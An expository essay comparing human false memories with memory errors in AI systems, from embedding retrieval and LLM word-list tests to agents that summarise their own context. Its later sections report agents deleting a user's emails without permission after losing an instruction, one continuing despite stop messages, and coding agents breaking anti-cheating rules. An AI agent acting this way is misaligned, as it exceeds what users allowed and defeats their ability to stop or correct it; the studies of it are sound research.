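Something similar may happen with decisions. In *Dual Processes in Decision Making and Developmental Neuroscience*, Reyna and Brainerd (2011) argue that fuzzy-trace theory predicts that reasoning improves as children grow up, but also that certain biases appear along the way. Their main example is framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are worded differently. In the standard problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One option saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody,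 which also comes to 200 on average. Most people prefer the certain option. But when the same options are described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do, most people prefer the gamble.

According to the theory, people drop the numbers and keep simple categories. In the first version, the choice is between saving some people and possibly saving nobody, so the certain option looks better. In the second, it is between some people dying and possibly nobody dying, so the gamble looks better. This would explain why framing effects get larger when the experimenter takes the numbers out of the problem, as Reyna (2012) reports in *A new intuitionism*. Poor arithmetic can hardly be the cause if the effect is strongest when there is no arithmetic to do.

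Young children seem to pay more attention to the amounts. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* summarises evidence that they choose roughly by expected value when given concrete props such as spinners and toy prizes. *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making* (Reyna and Ellis, 1994) compared preschoolers with second and fifth graders and found no framing effect in the preschoolers.

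*How Reasoning, Judgment, and Decision Making are Colored by Gist-based Intuition* (Corbin, Reyna and colleagues, 2015) predicts that reliance on gist also grows with expertise. If so, experienced professionals should show larger framing effects than students. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (Reyna, Chick and colleagues, 2013) tested this by giving 30 framing problems to 36 employees of a US intelligence agency, 63 students and 54 other adults who had finished college. The intelligence officers showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults came in between. An experimental manipulation based on the theory could also make the students look as biased as the officers, which suggests that the two groups differed more in how they approached the problems than in ability.

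Jarrett (2013), in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, notes that the sample is small for such a striking conclusion and that 16% of the officers were administrative staff. The officers also differed from the students in age, occupation and whatever leads people to join an intelligence agency. The study shows that experienced professionals can be more biased than students, but it cannot show that experience caused the difference.

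### Fewer mistakes, but more of one kind

Age and experience are indirect evidence about ability. In *Superior Pattern Detectors Efficiently Learn, Activate, Apply, and Update Social Stereotypes*, Lick, Alter and Freeman (2017) measured ability directly, using puzzles common in intelligence tests. In their first study, 271 people saw 36 cartoon aliens, each with a description of something it had done. In the descriptions, 80% of the blue aliens behaved badly and 80% of the yellow ones behaved well. People then reread some of the descriptions and had to pick the alien each one belonged to from a line-up of two blue, two yellow and two red aliens.

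People who were better at the puzzles picked the right alien more often. They chose aliens of the wrong colour less often, but they more often chose the wrong alien of the right colour, which Lick and colleagues count as stereotyping. The effects were small. On the study's figures, someone who solved 55% of the puzzles (about one standard deviation above average) would get about 0.45 more of the 12 line-ups right than someone who solved 21% (about one standard deviation below). The better solver would also make 0.85 fewer wrong-colour mistakes and 0.4 more right-colour mistakes. Right-colour mistakes would make up about 27% of the better solver's errors and 21% of the other's. Guessing would give 20%, because one in five of the wrong aliens has the right colour.

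Accuracy and stereotyping can rise together. Somebody who remembers nothing and guesses will, on average, get two of the 12 line-ups right and choose the wrong alien of the right colour in another two. Somebody who remembers only the colour can choose between two aliens instead of six, and will average six right answers and six right-colour mistakes. Somebody who remembers every alien makes no mistakes. So right-colour mistakes first increase as memory improves and then disappear. Whether a more able person makes more of these mistakes depends on whether they use the extra ability to learn the category or to remember the individual. In this study, more able people seem to have done both, and people were still far from remembering every alien.

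The later studies found similar effects with realistic faces and with money at stake, though ability never explained more than about 5% of the differences in stereotyping between people. When Lick and colleagues reversed the pattern, so that the faces that had gone with friendly behaviour now went with unfriendly behaviour, the better puzzle solvers changed their own behaviour more after only 18 new examples. Puzzle scores did not reliably predict how strongly people held existing stereotypes about men and women. Lick and colleagues suggest that slower learners may catch up over a lifetime. They also cite an analysis of many earlier studies in which people of higher ability were slightly less prejudiced, with a correlation of −0.19, which suggests that people who learn stereotypes easily need not be hostile towards the group.

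### Errors that shrink

Most memory errors become less common as children grow up. Rosendaul and colleagues cite a review of 18 experiments. In 15 of them, children became less suggestible and more accurate with age. Preschoolers did worst, partly because young children are more inclined to go along with an adult. But some of the experiments kept this pressure to a minimum, and false suggestions still seemed to alter the younger children's memories themselves.

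A stereotype can mislead younger children more than older ones. In one experiment, preschoolers heard in advance that a man called Sam Stone was clumsy. They later answered questions such as whether he had ripped a book on purpose or by accident, though he had not ripped one. Children of three and four produced many more false memories that fitted the stereotype than slightly older children did. All of them knew the stereotype, so differences in knowledge did not protect the youngest. Rosendaul and colleagues explain that the youngest children could not work out whether their ideas about Sam Stone came from seeing him or from hearing about him. Keeping track of sources improves with age, as does the ability to judge how well one has learned something.

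These findings suggest that errors increase with skill at extracting meaning when the wrong answer fits the meaning of the material and a person needs some relevant knowledge to arrive at it. "Sleep", the extra predator and the pistol are examples, and framing probably is too. Errors that come from poor attention, weak memory for detail, pressure from others or confusion about sources generally decrease. Many situations involve both types of error, and the trend then depends on which causes vary more among the people in the study. Older children make more errors than younger ones who lack the relevant category, but fewer than younger ones who have it, because older children are better at checking.

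Some evidence on decisions also suggests that errors decline with ability. *The role of intelligence in decision‐making in early adolescence* found that, among 11-year-olds doing gambling tasks, the more intelligent children chose the more likely outcome more often and bet more when the odds were good. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* found that more able people make fewer errors in choosing between gambles but are neither more nor less willing to take risks. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* cites experiments in which framing had a smaller effect when people had to deliberate. If relying on gist is partly a habit, people may be able to suspend it when they deliberate.

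### Age, experience and intelligence

Much of the evidence that ability increases bias comes from comparing age groups, and children change in many ways at once. Between six and eleven they learn thousands of words, go through several years of school and get better at concentrating. It is hard to say which of these changes produces a developmental reversal, where older children make more errors than younger ones, but knowledge is a strong candidate. Rosendaul and colleagues report that when younger children know more than older ones about a subject, such as the characters in a favourite cartoon, the younger children tend to make more associative errors. That would mean the reversal depends on what people know, and only indirectly on their age or ability.

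Age can also hide an effect of ability. Mirandola and Pazzaglia (2021), in *Working Memory Beats Age*, showed 98 children photographs of everyday episodes, such as two people getting ready for a date. The episodes ended well, badly or neutrally, and the picture showing the cause of the ending was missing. Many children later claimed to have seen it. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, improved steeply from first to eighth grade, but these errors did not change reliably with grade. Children with better working memory made fewer of them when the episode ended badly, though the correlation was only −0.25 and there was no reliable relationship for the other endings. A study that recorded only the children's ages would have missed the link with working memory. Conversely, in *Are Mid-Adolescents Prone to Risky Decisions?*, older participants took fewer risks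 to avoid losses, but differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, accounted for most of this apparent effect of age.

Random answers can also hide a bias or create the appearance of one. If a gamble is the better bet in seven choices out of ten, someone who tosses a coin will take it about five times and look cautious. The meta-analysis on risk preferences warns about errors of this type. Similarly, a child who answers framing problems at random will choose the gamble half the time in both versions and will seem immune to framing. Reyna and Ellis can answer this objection, because their preschoolers did respond to differences in the amounts. But the possibility of random answering is a reason to be careful with any finding that the least able group is the least biased.

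Expertise is no better a stand-in for ability, because its effect depends on what a person has practised. Intelligence officers spend their careers judging situations from incomplete information, which may well encourage them to go by the gist. Other training has the opposite effect, as *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports from Argentina. *Influential Cognitive Processes on Framing Biases in Aging* found no significant overall relationship between age and susceptibility to framing, although older people were more affected when the stakes were highest.

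One student in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment may illustrate what a very able person might do. After the test, she remarked that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a word that was not on them. She was the only participant who never falsely recalled a lure, and the researchers replaced her data with someone else's. One student is very little evidence, but she had probably grasped the themes at least as well as anyone in the room, and had noticed that she was supplying the missing words herself.

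## Do machines that store text by meaning remember things that were not there?

A program that searches for the exact word "sleep" will never find it in a list that lacks it, but it will also miss a note about insomnia. Many AI systems therefore search by meaning. They compute an embedding for each stored text and another for the question, then measure how similar the two are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system returns the texts with the highest scores, or every text that scores above a threshold.

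A search like this can only return texts that the system holds. If "sleep" was never stored, a search for it may still return "bed" and "rest" with high scores. A false memory arises only if a later step treats a high score as evidence that "sleep" itself was stored. Whether the system makes this mistake therefore depends as much on the rule that turns scores into answers as on the embeddings.

### Fourteen lures out of 24

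The main evidence that embeddings produce false memories comes from two 2026 papers by Sambartha Ray Barman and four colleagues. In the first, they used the model BGE-large to compute embeddings for 24 published word lists, each with 15 words and a critical lure. They chose a threshold at which the system accepted no unrelated words, but it still accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). They compared this with a figure of about 55% for people and noted that they had not tuned the threshold to match it.

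The machine's 55% matches the rate at which Roediger and McDermott's students recalled lures unaided, but this match is less impressive than it looks because the machine only had to accept or reject a word. That task is closer to their recognition tests, in which students accepted between 72% and 84% of lures.

The threshold is also puzzling. The second paper, *The Price of Meaning*, reports the same 58.3% for the same lists and embedding model, but at a threshold of 0.864 instead of 0.82. Both papers describe the threshold as one that lets in no unrelated words. A change in scoring may explain the difference. *The Price of Meaning* compares each test word with the average of the list's embeddings. In the first paper, studied words have a similarity of exactly 1.000, as they would if the researchers compared each word with the closest stored word, since a studied word is its own closest match.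 Even so, it would be quite a coincidence for both methods to accept exactly 14 lures. The thresholds that *The Price of Meaning* reports testing ran from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, so they did not include 0.864. The paper also gives 0.82 as the threshold for a different, smaller embedding model.

These details matter because small changes in the threshold have large effects. The first paper gives the scores of four lures, all between 0.819 and 0.835. A threshold of 0.81 would accept all four, but raising it to 0.84 would exclude them. The studied words on those lists scored 1.000, so a threshold of 0.90 would have accepted every studied word and rejected all four lures.

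A working system can seldom set its threshold that high, because people rarely search with the exact words they stored. For a question about "trouble sleeping" to find a note about insomnia, the threshold must be low enough to match different wording, and then a lure may pass it too.

### When no threshold will do

*The Price of Meaning* also contains a theorem about lures. Suppose that a system scores every item against one fixed query by taking the inner product of their embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Suppose too that the lure's embedding, c, is a weighted average of the embeddings of the studied items:

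c = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₖxₖ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The lure's score is then the same weighted average of the studied items' scores. An average cannot be lower than the lowest number that went into it, so any threshold that admits all the studied items admits the lure too.

For example, suppose three studied words score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, and the lure is their plain average, with a score of 0.88. A threshold of 0.89 rejects the lure but also rejects two of the studied words. A threshold of 0.87 rejects one studied word and still admits the lure. Admitting all three words requires a threshold of 0.86 or lower, which also admits the lure.

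A real lure will only be near such an average. If its distance from the average is δ and the query's embedding has length 1, its score can be at most δ lower than the average's score. The theorem guarantees that the lure clears the threshold whenever δ is smaller than the margin by which the weakest studied item clears it. With the threshold at 0.83, that margin is 0.03. A lure 0.02 away from the average scores at least 0.86 and clears the threshold, while one 0.10 away might score 0.78 and fall below it.

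Cosine similarity can favour the lure further because it ignores length, and the average of embeddings that point in different directions is shorter than the embeddings. If the three words have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, a lure that points exactly in the direction of their average scores about 0.945, higher than any word on the list.

The theorem doesn't assume noise, crowding or the passage of time, but it does assume that the query stays the same for every word. In an ordinary recognition test, the query changes. A system asked whether "bed" was on the list can search for "bed", find the stored copy and get a perfect score. The theorem fits more naturally when a system has kept only the gist of the list as a single summary, such as the average embedding, and compares every word with that.

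Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures were close enough to an average of the studied words for the theorem to apply, and call it "confirmed without exception". Yet their vector store rejected ten lures. If the theorem is right, the threshold on those ten lists must also have rejected some studied words or accepted some by too small a margin. The margins they measured therefore cannot be the margins at the threshold they used for the lures. People also miss some of the words they studied, so a system that rejects some words and accepts some lures is still a reasonable comparison with people, but the theorem does not make its errors inevitable.

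According to the paper, a system can avoid the problem if it stops searching by meaning, if it has an exact record or a separate checker, or if the number of independent ways in which its embeddings vary can grow without limit. The third is harder than making embeddings longer. In one language model that Barman and colleagues examined, the internal representations had 3,584 numbers but varied in only about 18 independent ways by one common measure. When they lengthened BGE-large's embeddings from 1,024 numbers to 4,096 by adding zeros, this measure did not change. That result is unsurprising, because zeros carry no information, and it is weak evidence about larger models with better training. The researchers also forced the stored embeddings to be at right angles to one another. Similar memories then stopped interfering, but the system could no longer find the right one.

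An exact record, such as the full text kept next to its embedding, is much easier to provide. *The Price of Meaning* treats this as a workaround outside the theorem. That is mathematically fair, but such an easy workaround is a serious objection to the claim that AI must remember things that were not there. The paper also says that the theorem shows only that these errors exist, and it treats their size as an engineering question.

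### Five kinds of memory

Barman and colleagues then compared five systems. The first, a vector store, finds the closest embeddings. The second, a graph memory, links similar texts and follows the links. The third and fourth used the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, once with facts in its context window and once with facts it had learned in training. The fifth searched for keywords and had a language model rank the results.

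| System | Lures accepted | Effect of adding similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Vector store | 58.3% | Accuracy falls gradually |
| Graph memory | 20.8% | Accuracy falls gradually |
| Language model, context window | 0% | Accuracy collapses between about 100 and 200 items |
| Language model, weights | 0% | Accuracy is lower on crowded topics |
| Keyword search | 0% | No effect |

The two zeros for the language model are one result. In both cases the researchers put the word list in the prompt and asked whether a word was on it, so the model could check. The test therefore doesn't measure false memories in the weights, where there is no list to check. Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring them. On 14,267 factual questions, the model was right every time when fewer than 50 sentences in a sample of Wikipedia resembled the question, but only 11% of the time when more than 1,000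 did. It also often gave a wrong answer of the right kind, as someone relying on gist might. However, questions that resemble many other sentences may be harder for other reasons.

Keyword search is immune to these false memories, but it agreed with search by embeddings on only 15.5% of queries, so using keywords alone loses much of what search by meaning offers. A system that found candidates by meaning and then checked their wording would lose much less.

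In the context window, the model was almost always right when fewer than 100 similar facts accompanied the correct one, and hardly ever right with 200 or more. Barman and colleagues attribute this sudden collapse to the same crowding that gradually makes a vector store less accurate. Their fitted curve is less abrupt than their description, with a midpoint at about 120 similar facts and an accuracy of roughly 65% at 100 and 8% at 200. Adding similar facts also lengthens the text, so the collapse could be due to length and have little to do with similar meanings.

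The five researchers conclude that AI memory needs new architectures as well as scale. All of them work at Sentra, a San Francisco company, and declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs. Given these ties and the unexplained thresholds, a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

### Larger stores

Independent work supports the idea that thresholds get harder to set as a memory grows. In *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied assistants that bring up old conversations without being asked. They counted a false alarm when an assistant brought something up although nothing in its store was relevant. The assistant does hold the text it mentions, so this is a mistaken match rather than a false memory, but both errors come from comparing a score with a threshold. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms with eight stored memories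 gave between 84% and 100% with 2,048.

Simple probability explains most of this. If each irrelevant memory has an independent chance p of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of N passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A 5% rate with eight memories means p is about 1 in 156. At that value of p, the rate is 34% with 64 memories and practically 100% with 2,048. To keep the rate at 5% with 2,048 memories, p has to fall to about 1 in 40,000.

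A threshold that strict also excludes relevant memories. Suppose the scores of irrelevant memories follow a bell curve, and those of relevant ones follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. If false alarms are held at 5%, Chen and Wang's formulas give an assistant with eight memories a 66% to 70% chance of bringing up the relevant one, and an assistant with 2,048 memories a chance of about 14%. They prove that when every memory is equally likely to be the relevant one, no other rule based on these scores can do better.

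So a system that stores more will make more errors of one kind or the other unless its scores also improve, though its designers can choose which kind. Chen and Wang tried a rule that compares the best match for the current message with the best matches for the user's earlier messages. The rule kept false alarms at 3% to 6% on one of their benchmarks. Language models that read the five best candidates before deciding started with fewer false alarms, but these also became more common as the store grew.

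Mistakes can also enter a memory before anyone searches it. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for the memory systems of AI agents, separately tests how these systems extract memories from conversations, update them and use them to answer questions. It reports persistent problems with accuracy.

### Language models with the list in front of them

Two other groups gave word lists directly to language models and reached apparently opposite conclusions. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, concluded that larger models are not prone to the kind of false reports that people make. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, listed false memories among the effects that models share with people.

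De Langis and colleagues put 12 lists in an opening message and then asked about 168 words, one at a time. They repeated this with 30 variations of wording and layout. The models had to answer with a single letter, without first writing out any reasoning. Cao and colleagues told the models to act as participants in a memory experiment and showed them 120 words from eight lists. They tested recognition straight away or after some arithmetic problems. In the table, the number after most model names is the model's size in billions of weights.

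| Study | Model | Lures accepted | Other absent words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma2-9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma2-27B | 0% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Llama3.1-70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Qwen2-72B | 0% | 0% |
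| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2-7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so its errors came from being bad at the task and not from the theme of the lists. Gemma2-9B is a better example of false memory because it made mistakes only about lures. In all three families the larger model accepted almost no lures, whereas de Langis and colleagues cite a human rate of 70% for their lists.

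GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often as other absent words, so, like people, it made more errors on lures. But it accepted them at only about a sixth of the human rate. With one lure for each of the eight lists, it would have accepted roughly one each time it took the test. The two smaller models that Cao and colleagues tested accepted none. Much of the disagreement is thus about what to call human-like, since one group went by whether the errors favoured lures and the other by how many errors there were.

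It is still odd that GPT-4.1 did worse than two much weaker models. The amount of material probably doesn't explain this, since the models that read 12 lists had more to remember. Telling a model to act as a participant might encourage it to imitate human mistakes, and although Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B had the same instructions, GPT-4.1 may have been better at playing the part. The wording of the prompt may also have mattered in some other way. De Langis and colleagues found that rewording a prompt sometimes reversed the order of two models, even when one had led by ten percentage points. Cao and colleagues used a single prompt for the word lists, so a six-point gap between lures and other absent words may disappear if the prompt is reworded.

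Both groups also used published lists, which may well have been in the models' training data, perhaps with an explanation of the trick. A model that recognises the test is like the student who told Roediger and McDermott what their lists were for. Recognising the test could help the model avoid the lure, or lead it to make the mistake expected of participants.

Cao and colleagues found far more false recognition when they used lists without a theme. In each run, GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, then judged whether it had seen each of those pairs and 980 new combinations of the same names. It accepted 16.9% of the new combinations when each name belonged to only one pair, and 52.5% when each name belonged to 20. It still recognised nearly all the real pairs, 97.0% in the first case and 98.8% in the second. False recognition also rose during the test, from 12.7% early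 on to 64.9% near the end, as questions piled up in the context window. Shared names also increase false recognition in people, but the effect is milder. In a 1983 experiment, their rate rose from 9% to 22% as the number of facts sharing a name went from one to four.

Invented names have no gist, so a summary of their meaning can hardly have caused these errors. The model seems to have added up how familiar the parts of a pair were, without always checking that they belonged together. So, as the previous section suggested, a machine can report things that were not there without abstracting anything. The experiment also shows that a model can have an exact record in its context window and still fail to use it properly. However, GPT-4.1 still recognised nearly all the real pairs with 980 of them in its context window, so the collapse that Barman and colleagues saw at 200 facts does not happen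 to every language model, although their task required the model to produce the answer, not just recognise it.

### Taking the list away

The small models in these tests could reject "sleep" without writing down any reasoning, which suggests that access to the exact words matters more than deliberate checking. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with hybrid models, which keep two records of what they have read. One is a cache with an entry for every word or piece of a word, which the model can look up later. The other is a recurrent state, a block of numbers that the model updates as it reads. Its size is fixed, so it has to compress a long text.

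Afendulev and colleagues had two small hybrid models read a text, deleted either the cache or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their usual accuracy at looking up exact items when they had only the cache, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state.

The same difference appeared with word lists. After reading "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and similar words, the models correctly answered that "sleep" was not on the list when they had only the cache. With only the recurrent state, they often answered that it was, though they seldom made this mistake with unrelated words. This is close to how fuzzy-trace theory explains the same mistake in people.

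The compressed record preserved parts of words as well as themes. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", models that had only the recurrent state often accepted "sunlight" as a word from the list, but they rarely did so if only one of its two parts had appeared. As with GPT-4.1 and the invented pairs, the parts were kept without the information about which ones went together.

Deleting half of a model's memory never happens in normal use, so the deletion itself may have caused some of the errors. To avoid this problem, Afendulev and colleagues also kept both records intact but combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. The models then took stored facts from the first text and the language of their answer from the second. This confirms that the two records serve different functions, but it is only indirect evidence about the false memories.

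## Does a model that must work from its own summaries fail as people do?

People usually have no exact record of what they have read or heard, so a fair comparison with them has to take that record away from the model. One way is to let a model read something, write its own summary and answer questions from the summary alone. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* uses this method to develop models that could stand in for human users when developers test AI assistants, because a model that remembers every word of a lesson is a poor substitute for a student.

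### Models told to forget

Fifty people and nine models did ten memory tasks. In one, the digit-span task, people repeat longer and longer sequences of digits until they fail. Others included retelling a story, answering questions about a passage after it had disappeared, and finding routes on a memorised map.

People recalled 6.88 digits on average, and all nine models recalled 20. On ten questions about a passage based on Wikipedia, people got about seven right and the models almost never made a mistake. A few of the smaller models did badly on some tasks, but most scores were close to perfect. The high scores are unsurprising, because the models still had the material in their context windows.

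The researchers then told the models to simulate a human participant, which made almost no difference to digit span. When they added that people have limited memory and sometimes make mistakes, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated 20 digits, but one version of Qwen3 fell to 4.3, well below the human average. Retelling the story was the only task where prompts like these made most models noticeably more human-like.

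Examples worked better, but only when they came from the same task. GPT-5.4's digit spans became more human-like after it saw five people's complete answers on the digit-span task. Seeing five people's answers on a word-recognition task did not help. Evidently, GPT-5.4 could copy a pattern of human forgetting from examples, but had not learned a general one from training on human text.

### Four slots

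The next step was to impose a limit. The researchers built a program called the Compactor, which works as follows.

1. The model sees the material and has a store with four slots, because psychologists estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind.
2. It writes a short summary into a slot under a label of its choice, such as "characters" or "theme". It can overwrite or delete a summary, but the program rejects a fifth.
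3. The program removes the material and calls the model again with only the question and the contents of the slots.

This brought the scores of most models closer to people's. The table gives the results for three of them.

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span (up to 20) | 6.9 | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| Words recognised before a third mistake (up to 100) | 34.5 | 30.7 | 19.2 | 40.2 |
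| Questions about a passage (10) | 7.1 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Questions about the order of events in a story (10) | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Questions about a map (15) | 11.0 | 11.1 | 14.9 | 14.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 20 digits through four slots, an average of five per slot. The prompt had described a chunk as one to three items and forbidden long runs, but the program limited only the number of summaries, so a model could escape most of the restriction by putting more in each one.

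In digit span, people and models also made different mistakes despite similar scores. People's wrong answers had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models given the reminder about human memory but no Compactor. These models typically reproduced the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do. Models with the Compactor often gave the beginning of the sequence correctly and then stopped.

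The researchers also measured how often a mistake on one digit was followed by a mistake on the next. This happened 71.2% of the time for people, 56.1% for models with the reminder and 94.1% for models with the Compactor. The models' mistakes were more scattered than people's with the reminder and more bunched together with the Compactor. The bunching is weak evidence about machine memory in general, because the Compactor's prompt instructed the model to form chunks from the beginning and accept that the rest would be lost.

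The researchers also tried replacing the four slots with one paragraph of free-form summary. On the two models tested, the Compactor gave more human-like scores on average across the tasks. The researchers attribute this to the limited store, but the prompts also differed. The free-form prompt told the model to write a summary that captured whatever the task would need, while the Compactor's prompt told it to be as imperfect as a real person, so either the store or the prompt could have produced the result.

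In terms of the four meanings of "inherit", the Compactor often matched the human error rate but not the human error composition. However, the detailed analysis concerned digits, which have no gist. Bartlett's kind of error could have appeared in the retold stories, but the researchers scored those by how similar their embeddings were to the original's, which cannot show whether a canoe has become a rowing boat. The closest thing to a direct test of the claim therefore leaves open its most interesting part, whether the model makes Bartlett's kind of error.

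Matching the human error rate may still be useful. In a small teaching experiment, 100 people each read an easier or harder version of a fictional biography and answered questions from memory. Llama 3 8B with the Compactor picked the biography that people would remember better in about 65% of pairs, compared with about 47% without it. Other models did not improve consistently.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

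Outside the laboratory, many models already work from their own summaries. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. All of this text accumulates in the model's context window. When the window is nearly full, the agent's software typically has the model summarise the work so far, then clears the window and has the model continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Its aim is to keep everything important, not to imitate human forgetting.

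In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, she called it a "rookie mistake".

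Compaction may not fully explain what happened. A screenshot shows that Yue messaged the agent several times to stop while it was deleting emails, and it carried on. Those messages were new, so an earlier summary could not have removed them. The agent may not have received them until it had finished its current commands, but we cannot tell from a single incident.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent an inbox and nearly the same instruction, let the text grow to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compacted it, and told the agent to continue. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of those sessions it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

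The instruction had survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing from the summary (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was present (8%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was therefore an important cause of the deletions, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even with the instruction in its context.

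In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary also changed the task, from the suggestions the user had asked for to deleting promotional and spam emails. This resembles Bartlett's findings more than a simple omission would, because an unusual request became a more ordinary one.

### What compaction drops

To measure the problem more generally, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions of this kind into long conversations and records of agents' work. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived compaction. That average includes two crude methods that do not write summaries, one of which keeps only the last five turns, and both preserved almost none of the instructions. Many of the test conversations were also artificial. Some joined more than 100 separate chats on similar topics, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first chat as expired, even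 though it mentioned "the rest of this session".

The results were still poor in 126 cases where programmers had included such constraints in real requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on longer jobs. In one job, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software from its behaviour and documentation. The first message set three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original program. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Some of this rise may come from the mix of models, if those that left out the most rules also summarised most often. The models did differ in how many rules they left out, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 0.51 per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex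 2.73.

The summaries left out rules even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. These omissions did not start the cheating, because the agents that broke the rules had begun to do so before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent in the middle of breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it, in which case the cheating would cause the omission.

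Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. They found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and 81% of them survived it. Compaction lost only 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The overall survival rate is high partly because Salle and colleagues counted descriptions of the product as constraints, which Wang and colleagues did not. Even so, about 74% of the other instructions survived, far more than in the earlier tests. The models and the material differed, so it is hard to say why.

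Ordinary performance tests can miss these losses. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and more often did not measurably change scores. An agent can recover much of what it needs by rereading the files it has written, but a rule that appeared only in the user's message will not be in those files.

GPT-5.3-Codex was more fragile. On a benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, it scored 0.38 when the software compacted its text at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. With the full text saved to a file and the agent told where to find it, the score fell further, to about 0.24. A saved file helps only if the agent rereads it, and rereading may take time and room in the context window.

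### From 18,282 tokens to 122

Summaries can also fail in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept notes on strategies for using apps such as email. After each task, a model rewrote the notes in full. At step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved before it started keeping notes.

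The researchers call this context collapse. They present one detailed case, so it is unclear how often a collapse of this size occurs. They also describe a slower problem, brevity bias, in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt converge on short, generic instructions. In earlier work they cite on software testing, the prompts became little more than requests to check that the program behaved as expected. This result does resemble overgeneralisation, since advice that applies to every program can leave out what the next one needs.

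The researchers had a model propose small additions to the notes, which an ordinary program merged into an itemised list, instead of rewriting the notes as a whole. This raised performance on agent tasks by an average of 10.6% over the methods they compared it with. They argue that people often benefit from concise generalisations, while language models do better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what matters themselves. If so, heavy abstraction is a poor strategy for these systems, and developers have a reason to move away from it.

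### Do agents forget like people?

Repeated compaction works like the chains of people in Bartlett's experiments, because the agent writes each new summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since. Once a summary leaves out a rule, nothing in the chain restores it.

In one set of agent records, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of the instructions when the text was 10,000 tokens long, and a smaller share as the text grew to 100,000. This is consistent with rate-distortion theory, since the summaries stayed roughly the same length and so had less room for each item in a longer text.

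The theory also helps explain which items disappear. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule about what not to touch, although it may then do the task wrongly. Similarly, people in the plant experiment remembered a feature better once they had learned to sort by it. Both cases fit the idea that limited memory goes to whatever seems most useful. Almost any well-designed system would use its memory this way, so machines need not have learned it from people.

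In other ways the losses look unlike human forgetting. People forget the wording of a sentence within a minute but usually keep its meaning. Compaction can remove the whole meaning of a short, simple instruction, even when the summary includes paragraphs about other things. A person who has built up many pages of working knowledge also doesn't normally lose more than 99% of it between one task and the next. None of these compaction studies gave people the same material to summarise and work from, so the comparison rests on psychologists' findings from other tasks.

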